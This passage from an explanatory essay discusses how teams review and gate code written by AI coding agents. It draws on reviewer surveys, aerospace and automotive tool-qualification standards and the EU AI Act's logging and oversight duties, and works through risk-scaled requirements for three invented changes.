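Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 respondents what they would usually do if part of a change was probably right but they couldn't verify it in the time they had:

| Response to unresolved doubt | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
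| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

The rest said it varied. Some of them said they tolerated more doubt about a human-written change if the team could roll it back, which fits the case for treating rollback as essential.

Respondents also chose the situations that would most often make them pause a review and ask for more information. Unclear ownership came up in 14.6% of answers about human-written changes and 29.3% of answers about AI-written ones. The technical reasons barely differed; missing or weak tests, for example, came up in 47.7% and 46.9% of answers, respectively. This suggests using the same technical requirements for all code and asking more firmly who is responsible for code that an agent wrote.

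Reviewers seem to want more than the name of a maintenance owner. When respondents chose the most useful information to receive with a change, 13.8% chose a named owner for human-written code and 12.6% did for AI-written code. The share who chose the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3% for human-written code to 33.9% for AI-written code. A team can test that statement by asking the owner to explain the riskiest step without consulting the agent.

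Respondents said what they would do, but their actual decisions weren't observed. Each respondent answered for both kinds of code, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, an AI label had no clear effect on what reviewers accepted. Blocking more often also isn't necessarily better. If a reviewer blocks a change without saying what would settle the doubt, its owner has to guess. A request such as "Show me what happens when the confirmation gets lost" is just as strict, and the owner knows what to do.

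### The older rule for generated code

Engineers who build safety-critical software had to decide when to trust generated code long before language models existed. Compilers generate machine instructions, and other tools turn diagrams of a control system into source code. DO-178C is the guidance for aircraft software, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools engineers use to make that software. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that engineers must qualify a tool if it could introduce errors and they want to rely on its output without fully verifying it. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it works consistently and suits its purpose.

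Suppose a tool generates the code that moves a wing flap. If engineers want to rely on the tool and skip some of the reviews or tests they would give a colleague's code, they first have to qualify the tool by showing that it is dependable. They don't have to qualify it if they do all of those checks.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, uses a sliding scale. Engineers ask whether a malfunction in the tool could put an error into a safety-related part of the car or hide one that is already there. They then judge how likely they are to prevent or detect the malfunction:

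| Could the tool introduce or hide a safety-related error? | Confidence in preventing or detecting it | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 1: no qualification needed |
| Yes | High | 1: no qualification needed |
| Yes | Medium | 2: qualification needed |
| Yes | Low | 3: qualification needed, with the strictest demands |

A coding agent that writes braking software could introduce a dangerous error. Whether engineers have to qualify the agent depends on how likely the rest of their process is to catch that error.

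### Why a language model is hard to qualify

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a program that searches software for faults, lists what DO-330 would require for the tool. Its developers would need a document defining the tool's intended behaviour and limits, a verification plan, a process for handling faults, and a system that keeps engineers on the qualified version. Each release that changes what the tool can do might need requalifying. The survey calls this ESBMC's most significant remaining certification problem, even though the tool has a much narrower job than a coding agent.

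The first document is already a problem for a language model, because a coding agent accepts almost any request in ordinary English and nobody can write down in advance the right output for all of them. A compiler has a defined input language and a defined meaning for every valid program, so a tester can tell when its output is wrong. With a coding agent, good results on a thousand requests don't establish much about the next one.

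Updates are another obstacle. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) says that engineers can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if its version, operating environment, requirements, qualification level and supporting records are all unchanged. If the tool changes, they have to analyse which parts of the earlier evidence still hold. A company that hosts a model online may replace it every few months. The agent's output also depends on its instruction file and the codebase it reads, and both can change daily.

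A company could run a model on its own computers, freeze the version, and set it to give the same answer to the same prompt. That would solve the problem of updates but not the lack of a specification, because the model could still give the same wrong answer every time.

The institutions that would have to accept the evidence aren't ready either. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) reports that carmakers require deterministic, auditable processes, and that assessment bodies such as TÜV and UL had no formal criteria for accepting certification evidence produced by machine learning. The paper is discussing documents such as failure analyses rather than program code, but a company trying to qualify a coding agent would probably have the same problem.

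For now, the practical course is to verify the output. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) does this with an established static analysis tool, checking models' code against MISRA C++, a set of rules for using C++ in critical systems. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an assistant for automotive engineers that can generate, edit and verify code. Its developers scored code on 822 functions held back for testing, but their checker only searched for text patterns, and they say production use needs the industry's established checking tools.

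Following a coding standard doesn't make code correct. A version of `batch_count` could obey every MISRA rule and still send an empty batch. But a rule checker or a small proof checker has a fixed version and a narrow task, so engineers can realistically qualify it. Ordinary software teams can apply the same idea without formally qualifying their tools, by relying on checks that stay the same when the model changes.

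### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these safeguards legal duties, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its duties fall on providers, which develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and on deployers, which use it professionally. Four articles cover logs and human oversight:

- Article 12, as artificialintelligenceact.eu publishes it, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use.
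- Article 19, in activeMind.legal's copy, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, requires a design that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.
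- Article 26, which the European Commission also publishes, requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk in the Act's sense.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Under the Council of the European Union's final text (2026), systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027, and those covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028. Machinery gets separate rules, due by the later date. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the postponement took effect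 on 27 July 2026 and left the underlying obligations unchanged.

Systems already on the market before these dates are mostly exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds that a provider can keep selling new units of the same model until then. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

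An ordinary coding assistant usually falls outside these high-risk rules. Software development isn't among the Annex III areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's draft guidelines describe the other route to high-risk status, which covers AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and applies only if the product needs an outside assessment. A tool that suggests code for a web shop is not a regulated product or a safety component of one.

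A system can count as a safety component even if nobody built it for safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the draft guidelines, it is enough that the system's failure would endanger health, safety or property. An agent that only proposes code for engineers to review is far from meeting that test. An electricity company that let an agent change its grid's live control software would have a much weaker case for treating it as an ordinary assistant.

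Software built with an assistant can be high-risk even if the assistant isn't. If an agent helps write an AI system that ranks job applicants, that system falls under the employment heading and will need logs and human oversight. Those logs would cover how the system ran but not which agent wrote its code, so a company could meet Article 12 and still be unable to trace a faulty line to its source.

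A basic log may be too little for a high-risk system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and errors isn't enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. This is a legal interpretation, not a court ruling, but it's good engineering advice. For example, a complete record of the model's output won't show whether an approver saw the warning on the screen.

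The duty on automation bias looks weaker than the duty to provide a way to stop the system. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias and gives providers and deployers unequal responsibility for reducing it. The survey of developers by Wu and colleagues suggested that awareness alone may not change much.

### Applying the criteria to three changes

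For most teams, then, the law leaves the decision to them. Here is how the four criteria apply to three invented changes, all written by an agent:

| | Throwaway script | Internal dashboard | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Combine 40 spreadsheets once, using copies | Show managers daily sales from a read-only copy of the database | Charge customers and retry failed payments |
| Likely harm from a fault | An hour of repeated work | Too much or too little stock | Many customers pay twice |
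| Way to halt or reverse | Already there, since the originals are untouched | Block unless someone can turn it off or restore the old version | Block without a rehearsed rollback, a switch that turns off retries, and a way to issue refunds |
| Record of what ran | Not needed | The usual Git history is enough | Block unless the record links the live version to its tests and approver |
| Accountable owner | The person running it | Block if nobody will maintain it | Block without an engineer who can explain it and a rota for emergencies |
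| Independent test | Compare the number of rows | Compare a day's total with the accounts, or mark the figures as unverified | Block until someone other than the agent has set the expected result for a lost confirmation |
| Separate human reviewer | Not needed | An AI review can replace one | Required, preferably someone who knows the payment code |

The dashboard needs an owner even though a fault would do only moderate harm. Managers may use it for years, and if someone later changes how the database records refunds, the sales figures could become wrong without any error message. An unverified total is acceptable for a while if managers know it is unverified, but it should block the release if the company will use the figures to calculate bonuses.

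A change's column depends on what the change can affect, whatever its author calls it. If the developer gives the throwaway script the password to the live customer database, the database needs a backup, and the script needs a limit on what it can delete, even if it will run only once. If the dashboard shows customers' names and addresses, a test that unauthorized employees can't open it becomes essential.

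### Whether strict gates waste effort

One objection to strict gates is that most changes are harmless, so the gates mostly delay good work. Rahman and colleagues themselves raise a similar concern, warning that always demanding extra checks on AI-written changes, regardless of the evidence already supplied, could waste reviewers' time and put well-tested work at a disadvantage.

Suppose the payment-service requirements take two hours per change. If the team of eight applied them to all 48 of its weekly pull requests, it would spend 96 hours a week on them, or 30% of its working time. Much of that time would go on changes to button colours and help pages.

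But the requirements can scale with risk. If 5 of the 48 changes affect payments, access rules or customer data, and the other 43 need ten minutes each, the total falls to about 17 hours. Rahman and colleagues similarly propose a short summary of origin and tests for routine changes, and more explicit assumptions, measurements or expert review for changes involving security, data migration or simultaneous operations. Their survey didn't test this proposal. Article 14 of the AI Act follows the same principle, requiring oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

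Several of the safeguards required for deployment take little work per change once they are set up. For example, a deployment system that records the live version and can restore the previous one will work for every change. The main recurring work is the independent test, which is required only for critical behaviour.

Scaling creates a risk that someone will classify a dangerous change as harmless. If that happens to one in 20 of the team's sensitive changes, about one a month will skip the strict gate. An update to a shared library can alter payments without touching a file with "payment" in its name. Software should therefore assign the level based on the files changed, the programs that depend on them and the permissions involved, much as Meta's RADAR excludes certain code from automatic approval. The agent shouldn't choose the level for its own work, and any reviewer should be able to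 raise it.

Strict gates are harder to justify for urgent fixes. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the payment service, waiting a day for the usual reviewer could do more harm than releasing an imperfect fix. The owner could reasonably release it after a quick test of the critical behaviour and get a full review the next morning. The team should still require a way to stop the change, because people make more mistakes in a hurry. Returning to the old version would reopen the flaw, so the team needs a switch that turns the affected feature off.
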